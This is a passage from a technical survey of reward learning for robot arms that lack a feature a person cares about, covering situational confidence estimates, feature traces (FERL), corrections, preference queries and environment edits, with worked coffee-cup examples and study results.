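|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 1 | 0.472 | 0.250 |
| A | 10 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| F | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| F | 1 | 0.269 | 0.294 |
| F | 10 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

A learner that fixes $\beta$ at 10 takes into account only that 0.012 is about three times 0.004. After one demonstration of F it is 77 per cent sure that the person mainly cares about the laptop, and after three it is 97 per cent sure, although that hypothesis gave each demonstration a chance of only about 1 in 80. The learner with the joint belief is 51 per cent sure after one demonstration and 52 per cent sure after three. Under both weights, $\beta = 0$ explains F best. At $\beta = 0$ every hypothesis gives every route the same probability, so the demonstration can't favour either weight. If the person had shown route A, the most probable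 combination would have been $w = 0.8$ with $\beta = 10$.

For these comparisons to mean anything, the weights must have a fixed length. Multiplying all the weights by 10 and dividing $\beta$ by 10 leaves $\beta R_w$ unchanged, so the two combinations predict exactly the same behaviour. A learner free to do this could turn any low $\beta$ into a high one by shrinking the weights. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length 1. (In the coffee example the two weights add up to 1, which serves the same purpose.)

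The learner's model is probably misspecified if confidence is low whichever weights it assumes. The rule is to raise a flag when

$$\arg\max_\beta\, b'(\beta \mid w) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in the hypothesis space.}$$

Route F triggers the flag because the most probable $\beta$ is zero for both weights. The designer has to choose the threshold $\epsilon$, and Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating it with a few simulated movements. They propose that when the flag is triggered, a robot that shares a task with a person should stop and ask for clarification, while a robot that works alone beside someone could ignore the input.

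### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

In the demonstrations, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm that held a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The researchers couldn't sum over every possible movement, so they sampled 1,500, each of which was the best under some random set of weights. They considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100.

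When participants were trying to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with high confidence. In the other two, the cup came too close to the laptop. With all 12 demonstrations together, the learner still found the correct weights, but the most probable $\beta$ was about 1, compared with 100 for one good demonstration. Two poor demonstrations lowered $\beta$ that much, so it reflects the quality of the input as well as the model.

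The participants then had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but none of the robot's features measured that distance. The learner's belief spread evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of $\beta$. Adding the remaining demonstrations lowered its confidence further.

A feature the robot already has can also look missing. In another task, the participants had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance to the table at every point along the way, so the best movement by that measure goes straight down and then slides just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural but scores worse on that measure, so a single demonstration gave no clear answer. All 12 together still led to the correct weights with reasonably high confidence.

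### Avoiding the body, read as avoiding the laptop

In the fourth task, the participants again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some took the shortest path around themselves and ignored the laptop, and the learner's confidence was rightly low for every hypothesis. Others happened to stay far from the laptop as well. For one of these demonstrations, the learner was highly confident that the person cared only about the laptop. After all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was low overall, with slightly more support for the laptop hypothesis than for the others.

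Situational confidence measures how well a hypothesis fits what the person did. Somebody who cared only about the laptop would have moved the cup in almost the same way, so the fit was good and the robot had nothing to flag. The same coincidence arose when the laptop sat on the person's knees. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but find the result reasonable, because the robot either does its original task well by means of another feature or has low confidence. But relying on another feature works only until somebody moves the laptop, and the robot's earlier high confidence would then count in favour of carrying the coffee past the person's chest.

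More demonstrations can help if they vary enough to break the coincidence, as the shortest paths did here. Adding features makes the problem worse, because in a rich hypothesis space nearly any single demonstration fits some hypothesis, and a missing feature looks like slight noise. The researchers consider this their most fundamental limitation. The robot would need a large and varied set of demonstrations to find that no hypothesis explains them all.

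### How much effort a push took

A correction gives the robot much less information than a demonstration. The person pushes the arm once, while it is moving, and the robot has to update its weights fast enough to change the rest of its path. The joint belief is too slow to compute for that, so Bobu and colleagues first estimate $\beta$ from how efficient the push was and then decide how much the robot should learn from it.

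The robot works out how the push $u$, a set of forces on its joints, changes its planned path from $\xi_R$ to $\xi_H$. It then computes $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed its modelled features by the same amount:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u'} \lVert u' \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \Phi(\xi_{u'}) = \Phi(\xi_H),$$

where $\xi_{u'}$ is the path that push $u'$ would produce. People prefer not to work harder than they need to. If somebody wanted just this change in the modelled features, their push should be close to $u^*$. Assume that they choose among the pushes with the same effect, favouring smaller ones, and approximate the sum over those pushes by a bell curve around $u^*$. The probability of the actual push is then proportional to

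$$\beta^{k/2}\, e^{-\beta\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of a push and $\lambda$ says how much people mind effort. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $k/(2\beta) = \lambda(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)$, and so

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}.$$

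The denominator is the wasted effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, pushes have two dimensions, and $\lambda$ is 1. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with a force of 2 and accidentally sideways with a force of 0.3. The smallest push with the same effect has a force of 2, so $\hat\beta = 1/(4.09 - 4)$, or about 11. Someone else, who wants the cup farther from their body, pushes sideways with a force of 6 and incidentally down with a force of 2. The cup's height changes by the same amount, but $\hat\beta = 1/(40 - 4)$, or about 0.03. A learner that used only the change in height would interpret the two pushes the same way.

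Whether 0.03 is low depends on the units and on $\lambda$, so the researchers compared $\hat\beta$ with values from real pushes. They asked 12 more people to correct one feature at a time, either the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its tilt, while the arm followed a fixed path without learning. They then ran the estimate with different features removed from the robot's list. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the list included the feature being corrected. Without that feature, it was close to zero, but the pushes had still changed the modelled features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have learned something false from them.

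From these data the robot gets the probability $P_1$ that its features explain a push with a given $\hat\beta$, and $P_0 = 1 - P_1$. Let $\Delta = \Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)$ be the change in the modelled features. The usual update, in terms of rewards, is $w' = w + \alpha\Delta$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The new one is

$$w' = w + \alpha\,\rho\,\Delta, \qquad \rho = \frac{P_1\, e^{w' \cdot \Delta}}{P_1\, e^{w' \cdot \Delta} + P_0\,(\nu/\pi)^{k/2}\, e^{-\nu \lVert \Delta \rVert^2}}.$$

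The update finds the most probable weights, given a belief centred on the current ones. The person may have wanted $\Delta$, which the exponential in $w' \cdot \Delta$ expresses. Or $\Delta$ may be a by-product of some other aim, which the robot models as random noise around its current path, with $\nu$ setting how narrow the noise is. The factor $\rho$ is the first explanation's share of the two combined. At $\rho = 1$ the robot updates as usual, at 0.05 it moves its weights a twentieth as far, and at 0 it leaves them unchanged. Since $w'$ appears on both sides, the program solves the equation numerically.

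If the noise setting $\nu$ is very small or very large, the second account loses all its probability and the robot learns from everything again. Bobu and colleagues set $\nu$ by hand using the calibration data and say they can't yet do so automatically.

### When the robot learns from the corrections

In the user study, another 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. The four tasks followed a two-by-two design, comparing the usual fixed-$\beta$ method with the new one and a known feature with a missing one. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant first saw the path the robot should end up taking, so that everybody taught the same thing. Regret was the difference in feature values between that path and the robot's actual one.

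When the robot's model included the feature that the person was correcting, the two methods had nearly the same regret ($p = 0.9991$). When it lacked the feature, the new method had significantly lower regret ($p = 0.001$), and its weights changed less. The new method therefore seems to lose little performance when the model is complete, though a study with 12 participants and four tasks could have missed a small loss.

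The participants reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes with the new method. They did not think the robot understood the task better or finished it closer to the way they wanted. This makes sense, because discounting a push protects the weights on the known features but doesn't teach the robot the missing one. If the robot has no feature for tilt, a person who wants the cup upright has to hold it upright every time.

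### Steering and giving orders

A robot's belief about a person's goal can be a poor guide to whether it understands them. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied a person who steers a robot arm while the robot guesses their goal and helps them reach it. Suppose the person's movements have a probability of one in a billion if they want the cup and one in a trillion if they want the plate. Scaling these probabilities to add up to one makes the robot 99.9 per cent sure that they want the cup. In a test with a goal outside the robot's list, its belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, and a robot that took control in proportion to belief would have left the person with no control.

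Zurek and colleagues instead estimate a separate $\beta$ for each goal. The formula resembles the one for corrections:

$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{t\,k}{2 \times (\text{extra cost of the person's path, compared with the best path to } g)}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of time steps so far, included because anyone who steers for longer wastes more movement. The person's share of control is 1 if $\hat\beta_g$ for the most likely goal is below 1, and $1/\hat\beta_g$ otherwise. If $\hat\beta_g$ is low for every goal, the robot concludes that the person's goal is missing from its list.

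Eleven people tried this on a simulated arm that they moved with a keyboard. When the robot knew the goal, the method did about as well as ordinary assistance, which always helps towards the most likely goal. When the task was new to the robot, participants made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with ordinary assistance. They did about as well as with no assistance, which is about the best one could hope for when the robot doesn't know what the person is doing. Ordinary assistance did better on one measure, the smoothness of the movement, when people tried to pour from a cup. The researchers think this is because the assistance dragged the arm to the wrong place and kept people from pouring.

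Orders can also reveal a missing feature. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot receives an order at each step, infers the person's weights from all the orders so far, and takes the best action under those weights, even if the person ordered something else. This can help a person who makes mistakes. But in simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it should have, and could earn the person less reward than a robot that always obeyed.

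A robot that has received only one order, and picks the weights that make that order most probable, will obey it unless no weights make it the best option. For example, if the weights on speed and laptop clearance can't be negative, the robot would refuse a first order to take route C from the original kitchen, because A or B always scores higher. To test for missing features, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If it often would not have, it concludes that its features are probably wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and as much when none were.

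The test is weaker when the robot's list of features is nearly complete. The simulated person cared about ten features and chose from ten options with random feature values. With nine or more features on the robot's list, each of the ten options is best under some weights, so a robot that lacks only one of the ten features would pass every time. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few, which makes them more obedient but also leaves less for this test to detect.

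### Two comparisons that contradict each other

With demonstrations, pushes and orders, the person decides what to show the robot. In a comparison, the learner chooses two options and the person picks one, so evidence of a bad fit has to come from several answers that no single hypothesis explains.

The coffee robot has already received two such answers, A over B and then D over A. Together they eliminated both hypotheses of a learner that assumes perfect answers, and no other weights would have fit both answers either. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights on speed and laptop clearance. B and D look the same to the robot, so in both questions A scores $w_1 - w_2$ more than the other route. The first answer requires this difference to be positive, and the second requires it to be negative.

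If the learner allows for mistakes, the probability of the two answers is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}, \qquad g = \beta\,(w_1 - w_2).$$

At $w = 0.8$ and $\beta = 10$ this is 0.0025. Its maximum is 0.25, at $g = 0$, which happens either when $\beta = 0$, meaning low confidence, or when $w_1 = w_2$, however high $\beta$ is. In the second case the person values speed and a dry laptop equally, and so has no preference in either question. The flag stays down because this one hypothesis still gives no reason to infer low confidence.

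A second contradiction with a different trade-off rules out the remaining hypotheses. Suppose two more pairs of routes each differ by 1 in speed and −0.5 in laptop clearance, and the person again gives opposite answers. A hypothesis fits both answers only if $w_1 = 0.5\,w_2$. This and the earlier condition can both hold only if both weights are zero, which the fixed length forbids. Ruling out every hypothesis this way takes at least four answers with two features and at least $2k$ answers with $k$ features. For the seven driving features that Basu and colleagues used, that means at least 14 questions arranged in matching pairs.

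Contradictions can take other forms, such as a circle of preferences, but none can arise while the modelled differences in the questions so far are linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, if weights can be negative, some weights fit every answer, whatever the person said. With seven features, the first seven questions can all be independent, and their answers would then reveal nothing wrong. Wilde and colleagues' mobile robot, which had 19 weights, usually needed only five questions in all.

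A learner that chooses questions well makes contradictions even rarer. After the person picks A over B, comparing A with D looks to the robot like a question it has already asked, so it expects to learn almost nothing from the answer. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this a rule. Their learner, whose reward model can be a neural network, asks about a pair only if some of its remaining hypotheses favour one option and some favour the other. Every answer therefore rules out some hypotheses, which reduces the number of questions needed, but some hypotheses always remain. A learner that follows this rule one question at a time can never run out of hypotheses, even if none of them is near the truth.

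Xie and colleagues ask their questions in batches, so two answers in one batch can still clash. They attribute such clashes to false answers. They prove that, without a safeguard, a single false answer permanently rules out the person's true reward function. Their learner therefore assumes that up to a certain share of each batch may be false, and keeps any hypothesis that disagrees with no more than that share of the answers. This protects the learner against careless people, but it would also let the learner disregard a carsick passenger's honest answers if there were few enough of them.

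Repeating the questions would distinguish the two. If the learner asks each question $n$ times, the chance that a person always gives one answer to "A or B?" and always the opposite answer to "A or D?" is at most $2/4^n$, under any weights and any $\beta$. That is 50 per cent for one round, 3 per cent for three and 0.2 per cent for five. The ten questions in five rounds would give strong evidence that something is missing, but they would use up the person's patience, and nearly all of them are worthless by the learner's own score.

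### Other reasons for a bad fit

Low confidence has several possible causes besides a missing feature, and Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong model of how people choose. The most ordinary cause is clumsiness. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very noisy operator heading for a known goal might seem to be heading for a new one. Repetition helps distinguish clumsiness from a missing feature, because a clumsy person errs in a different direction each time, while someone with an unmodelled reason keeps doing the same thing.

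Repeating questions helps less when the false answers follow a pattern. Xie and colleagues mention plain mistakes, malicious interference and the difficulty of ranking two equally bad movements as causes of false answers. Someone who misreads the question and always picks the worse option would produce no misfit, because the opposite weights explain every answer perfectly. People may also change their minds partway through, which Bobu and colleagues leave for future work.

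The robot may also be wrong about what the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices. The robot can easily detect its mistake when the person does something it thought impossible, but a choice that was also on the robot's list, like the shopper's, doesn't look odd.

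Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated people who showed a robot a path across a grid with lava in it. In one case the person considered only paths that ended at the goal square, and so had to show a long path through some lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava, so it badly misjudged what they wanted. In the worst cases of this kind, a robot can conclude the opposite of the truth. But in their randomised tests the median regret was zero for every type of mistake, so a wrong list of options often does no harm.

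The estimate for corrections also assumes that the person can make the smallest push that would produce the change they want. A person in a wheelchair who can reach only the robot's forearm may have to push hard at an awkward angle just to lower the cup. The robot would treat much of that effort as wasted, give the push a low $\hat\beta$ and ignore it, even though it has a feature for what the person wants.

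Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study badly learned features, a cause of low confidence that is harder to tell from a missing feature. In their example, a robot learned to keep away from a laptop while a vase stood on top of it. Later somebody moves the laptop but leaves the vase. The feature the robot learned may depend on the position of either object. If it depends on the vase, the robot passes over the laptop, the person pushes the robot away, and confidence is low for every weight, just as if the robot had no such feature.

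Earlier methods would respond by having the person teach a new feature. If the person does this every time something moves, the list of features keeps growing with near-duplicates, which give the learner more ways to misinterpret a push. Lourenço and colleagues propose that the robot first use the corrections it receives near the object to work out which of its features, if any, relates to that object. If it finds one, it generates extra training data with the object in other positions and retrains that feature. It asks the person to teach a new feature only if it finds none.

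## Teaching a robot arm the feature it lacks

When a robot has no feature for something a person wants, the person can teach it one by moving its arm. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) ask the person to move the arm to a place where the feature is strong and guide it to a place where the feature is weak, a movement they call a feature trace. To teach the coffee robot about closeness to their body, someone would start with the cup in front of their chest and move it away until they felt comfortable, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions. This is easier than rating a few thousand arm positions from 0 for well away from them to 1 for much too close. That many ratings would be too tedious, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on such things.

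### From a push to a new feature

The method, FERL for short, starts when a person pushes the arm while it is working. The robot estimates its situational confidence $\hat\beta$ from the effort that the push wasted. If $\hat\beta$ is at least 0.1, the robot adjusts its weights as usual. If it is lower, the robot stops and does the following:

1. It asks the person for a number of feature traces, usually ten in the experiments.
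2. It trains a small neural network on them, which takes the positions of the arm and the objects and returns a value for the new feature.
3. It adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero.
4. It returns to the push that it could not explain and uses it to set the new weight.
5. It plans a new path and carries on.

The fourth step is necessary because the robot can't learn from the traces what the person likes. Someone who wants the cup kept away from their chest and someone who wants it brought closer would teach closeness with the same movements, so the robot can learn only from the push which way they want the arm to go.

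In the coffee example, closeness to the person is 1 for routes A and B and 0 for C. The robot has settled on weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for laptop clearance, and the person pushes it from A towards C. FERL changes only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, because Bajcsy and colleagues found in 2018 that people more easily correct one feature at a time. Here that feature is closeness, which fell by 1, so its weight goes from 0 to $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Route A now scores $0.8 - \alpha$, B scores $0.2 - \alpha$ and C still scores 0.792. The robot therefore takes C if $\alpha$ is above 0.008, which it had not done earlier even after a hundred honest answers to the right question.

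The new feature also makes the right question much more informative. Suppose the robot thinks closeness is equally likely to have a weight of 0 or −1. With a rationality parameter of 10, asking the person to compare A with C now has an information gain of about 0.33 bits, roughly 2,000 times as much as before.

### What the network learns from a trace

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the states that the arm passes through in a trace, in order, and let $\phi(s)$ be the network's value for a state. The feature should never rise along the trace, so $\phi(s_i) \ge \phi(s_j)$ whenever $i < j$. Since people's hands wobble, FERL treats this as a strong tendency and uses the same kind of formula that other learners use for comparisons, with a feature in place of the reward:

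$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

This is the probability that $s$ shows more of the feature than $s'$. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, an extended account of the method, write the training loss as

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{matched}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big].$$

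Each ordered pair consists of an earlier and a later state from the same trace. Suppose a trace has three states and the network gives them the values 1, 0.5 and 0. The three pairs have probabilities of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.62, and their total loss is 1.26. The loss would be 2.08 if the network gave all three states the same value, and 3.26 if it reversed the values.

A trace of $n$ states yields $n(n-1)/2$ ordered pairs. The traces in the 2022 paper averaged 31 states, which gives 465 pairs for one trace and roughly 4,650 for ten. In a 31-state trace, the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply the other 435. The distant pairs still make the training signal more reliable, because a wobble can easily put two neighbours in the wrong order but is much less likely to reverse two states at opposite ends of the movement.

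Ordered pairs only compare states within a trace, so the network could give the first state of one trace a value of 1 and the first state of another a value of 5. Matched pairs prevent this. Each pairs the first states of two traces, or the last states, and its part of the loss is smallest when both states have the same value. Ten traces give only 90 matched pairs. To keep the ordered pairs from outweighing them, the researchers enter each matched pair five times and set $\lambda$ to 10, which gives the matched pairs a total weight of 4,500. The program also rescales the network's output so that the new feature's weight is comparable with the other features' weights.

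The order of the states gives little information about how steeply the feature falls between the two ends. Someone who dislikes the cup at 15 centimetres nearly as much as at 5 would make the same movement as someone who hardly minds it at 15. In a weighted sum, that difference determines how large a detour the robot will take. Users can give a percentage for a trace that starts or ends partway up the scale, which helps a little, but then they have to supply numbers again.

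### Six features on a real arm

A person who knew how the algorithm works taught six features to an arm with seven joints:

- height above the table
- how far the coffee cup is from upright
- closeness to a laptop, up to 30 centimetres away horizontally
- the same closeness, with the laptop somewhere new during the test
- closeness to a person, reaching three times as far in front of them as at their sides
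- closeness to either of two objects and, to a lesser degree, to the line between them

The researchers recorded 20 traces per feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the pair of objects. They trained networks on different numbers of these traces and compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features. Across the six features, as the number of traces rose, the error fell significantly and depended less on which traces the network received. With ten traces, the learned features closely resembled the true ones, except that the network learned only the general shape of the two-object feature.

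These results depended on which measurements the network received, which a person teaching the robot at home would also have to choose carefully. The robot had 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and the objects, and nine for the orientation of its hand. When the network received all 36, it picked up accidental correlations, and the features for the person and the moved laptop suffered most. The researchers therefore gave it only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. They also tried a program that trained both versions on half the traces and kept the one that did better on the other half. It chose correctly in about 85 per cent of experiments, and a wrong choice made the feature worse. When the network received only the nine numbers that locate the hand and the two objects, it also learned the two-object feature in detail. FERL removes the need to write the formula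 for a feature, but it works best when somebody knows which measurements the formula would use.

### Against a reward learned from raw states

A robot could also learn the whole reward from its raw measurements, without learning the missing feature separately. For comparison, Bobu and colleagues built a neural network that did this from complete demonstrations of the task. Training raised the reward of the demonstrated paths and lowered that of the paths the network currently favoured. The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by choosing varied and informative demonstrations, which averaged 61 states compared with 31 for a trace, and by giving the network the values of the features the robot already knew.

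In the first set of tests, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop, height above the table or closeness to the person. One of the known features had a true weight of zero, to test whether the methods would ignore it. FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the rival's at every amount of data. It also improved steadily with more traces, while the rival's did not. On 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, FERL's paths also scored higher on the true reward.

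In the second set of experiments, the robot began with no features. The true reward depended on one, two or three features, and the teacher taught each separately before giving one to three demonstrations to set the weights. The baseline received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. It eventually learned the one-feature reward well, since height above the table is simple. FERL did better on the harder tasks, but the evidence is weaker for the resulting paths than for the reward itself. The difference in paths was not significant over all three tasks, and became significant ($p = 0.0097$) only after the researchers dropped the one-feature task.

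Both sets favour FERL in one respect, since the true reward was always a weighted sum of features that a person can trace, as FERL assumes.

### Novice teachers

Because the pandemic prevented a laboratory study, 12 people used a mouse to move a simulated arm on a screen. Eleven were men, all were between 18 and 30, and all had technical backgrounds. After watching an instruction video, they practised on one feature and saw a picture of what the robot had learned. They then taught the robot height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to the person, giving ten traces for each feature and getting no feedback until the end.

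The features that the 12 participants taught were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. Their error was not significantly higher than the expert's ($p = 0.096$), but with so few people this is weak evidence that the two were equally good, and the researchers don't claim they were. The participants mostly said they knew which traces to give, but several complained about the mouse, which moves in two dimensions while the arm moves in three.

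How useful these features were depended on how many of them the robot needed:

| Features the robot had to learn | Teacher | FERL's reward compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, real arm | Closer to the true reward ($p < 0.0001$) |
| One missing feature | Novices, simulator | Closer to the true reward ($p < 0.0001$) |
| All of one to three features | Expert, real arm | Closer to the true reward ($p < 0.0001$) |
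| All of one to three features | Novices, simulator | No significant difference |

With one missing feature, the novices' errors were small enough that FERL still outperformed the competing method, even though that method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. The advantage disappeared when novices taught every feature. Errors in all the features carry over into the combined reward, and adjusting the weights cannot fix a feature with the wrong shape. Bobu and colleagues advise caution about this result, because the competing method had better data and the mouse made teaching difficult. They may be right, but no later test with novices on a real arm settles the matter here. In the novice tests, an expert still supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights, so no novice carried out the whole process.

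### Corrections without named features

A person may not want to stop working to give ten traces. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that learns a reward directly from its state, without features, and treats each input from the person as better than something else they could have done.

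For a correction, let $\xi_r$ be the part of the path that the robot had planned and $\xi_c$ the path along which the person moved it instead. The program also makes altered copies $\hat\xi_c$ of the person's path by bending it smoothly at random. It then trains the reward to minimise

$$L = -\log P(\xi_c \succ \xi_r) - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\xi_c \succ \hat\xi_c)\big],$$

where $P$ is the usual answer model for comparisons. The person's path should score higher than the robot's own and higher than its bent neighbours. Demonstrations and comparisons add similar terms. The robot trains three networks on the same data and plans the path with the highest total reward.

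Unlike a robot using FERL, this one doesn't need to work out whether a push makes sense. It learns immediately from a push that keeps hot coffee away from someone's chest, even though nobody has mentioned the chest. But it also learns the push's flaws. If the person always stops short because they can't reach across the table, the robot learns to stop short too. Mehta and Losey name such persistent biases as a limitation.

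They compared their method with FERL and with Coactive, which adjusts the weights on the features it has and assumes none are missing. Ten simulated people taught a real six-jointed arm to reach a goal while staying low over the table, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright. Each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. Every task involved two features, the distance to the goal and how the arm got there.

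| Features the robot knew | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Same as both rivals | Same as Coactive, worse than FERL | Worse than both |
| Only the distance to the goal | Same as Coactive, better than FERL | Better than both | Better than both |
| Neither | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

The entries compare the regret of Mehta and Losey's method after 20 inputs with that of its rivals, and "same" means no significant difference. A learner with a good list of features does better than one without. When a feature was missing, however, the method without features usually had lower regret, even compared with FERL, which was designed for this situation. It is unclear how much teaching FERL received. Mehta and Losey describe ten traces per missing feature on top of the 20 inputs, but in discussing the results they say FERL learned the feature from the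 first four interactions. The difference matters because Bobu and colleagues found that four traces were enough only for the simplest features.

Another of their experiments shows how comparisons mislead a learner that is missing a feature. They simulated 500 people who cared to different degrees about a robot's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. Each person gave one demonstration and answered ten comparison queries. A learner with all three features did better than the method without features. A learner with only two did worse than that method, and got worse as it received more answers.

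The same experiment tested question selection without a list of features. The robot scored each possible comparison by information gain, using its three networks as the hypotheses. Questions chosen this way led to significantly lower regret than random ones. The learner could ask about things that nobody had named, but only because the robot's state contained the positions that determine all three distances.

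In a user study, 15 participants each taught a seven-jointed arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup low over the table, keeping away from the participant, or scooping and then pouring. Each participant gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The method had lower regret than all three comparison methods on keeping away, and lower regret than two of the three on the other tasks. FERL was not one of the comparison methods, so this work includes no comparison of feature traces with corrections alone on real users.

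A robot that learns a named feature can reuse it. If a guest doesn't mind the cup passing close by, the FERL robot can set that feature's weight to zero, whereas a robot whose reward has no features needs further teaching. An engineer can also plot the learned closeness feature over the room to check whether it looks right. Mehta and Losey warn that, unless a designer sets limits, they can't guarantee that their robot will learn behaviour that is safe around people.

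### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Guiding an arm away from a laptop also takes it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason the person moved it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person move objects instead, while the robot repeats the same movement, until that movement is acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path stay the same, so none of them can explain the edit.

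Edits can also convey preferences that pushes can't. Suppose somebody wants a cup kept away from a laptop, and both are on the table. They can show this by moving the cup, whereas pushing the arm alone wouldn't change the distance between the two objects.

The original FERL network has trouble with this kind of evidence, because it receives the positions of the arm and the objects as separate numbers and has to discover for itself that the distance between them is what matters. Ngui and colleagues therefore tried other networks. Their relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its distance, its type and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. It also includes the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. A single network $g$ scores this description $r_o$ for every object $o$, and a smooth version of the maximum combines the scores:

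$$\phi = \mathrm{softplus}\Big(\tau \log \sum_o e^{\,g(r_o)/\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

A softplus function keeps the result positive, and the program then rescales it to between 0 and 1. Moving a laptop to the left changes its position relative to the hand in the same way as moving the hand to the right, so the model can learn from either kind of trace. The researchers also tested two graph models, which receive the corners and centres of the objects and have to learn the relations between them.

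They ran three tests, with traces that they made themselves and five training runs for each number of traces:

- **Avoiding a laptop.** All the models, including FERL's, learned the feature from traces of the arm. When the traces moved the laptop instead, only the relational model learned the same feature as before. FERL found small regions directly over the laptop, and the graph models marked off far too wide an area.
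- **A cup beside the laptop.** The robot should avoid the laptop but may pass over the cup. With traces of the arm, every model learned to avoid the place where both objects had stood. With traces that moved the laptop away from the cup, the relational model learned roughly the right feature. The graph models again covered too wide an area, and FERL did not link the feature to the laptop.
- **An open cup.** The robot should avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the arm with an open cup and added an equal number of traces with a closed cup that expressed no preference. FERL, which receives no attributes, learned the same feature for both cups. The graph models had almost no error with the closed one.

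The case of the cup beside the laptop is the strongest evidence for edits, because changing the network alone did not solve the problem. The open-cup test used no edits. In Lourenço and colleagues' example of the vase on the laptop, a person could have moved the laptop and left the vase to show which object they meant.

An edit can still be ambiguous. Moving the laptop away from the arm's path may also bring it nearer the table's edge or farther from a glass of water, and a model that considers relations between objects must infer which change mattered. Edits also can't teach an attribute that nobody has entered, and Ngui and colleagues specified the attributes and types by hand. They have not yet run a user study, so we don't yet know how people would choose between moving the arm and moving the furniture.

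### Which feature to teach first

A person with several features to teach has to start with one of them. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, offer a rule based on how much harm the learner's blind spots could do. Their teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w^*$. The learner sees only $A\,\Phi(\xi)$, where $A$ is a matrix that they call its worldview. The coffee robot sees speed and laptop clearance but not clearance from the person, so its worldview is

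$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a change $v$ in the features satisfies $Av = 0$, the learner can't see it. The teaching risk is the most that an invisible change of length 1 could add to the true reward:

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\; \lVert v \rVert \le 1} w^* \cdot v.$$

In the coffee example, $w^* = (0.8, 0.2, 1)$ and the learner misses only changes in the third feature, so the risk is 1.

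The risk limits how badly a learner can do after copying a demonstration. Suppose the teacher demonstrates $\xi_T$, and the learner finds a behaviour $\xi_L$ that matches it to within $\varepsilon$ in everything the learner can see. The difference between their features has a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part has a length of at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of $A$, a measure of how faintly the learner sees the faintest thing it can see. The invisible part is no longer than $D$, the largest distance between the features of any two behaviours. Adding up what each part can cost gives

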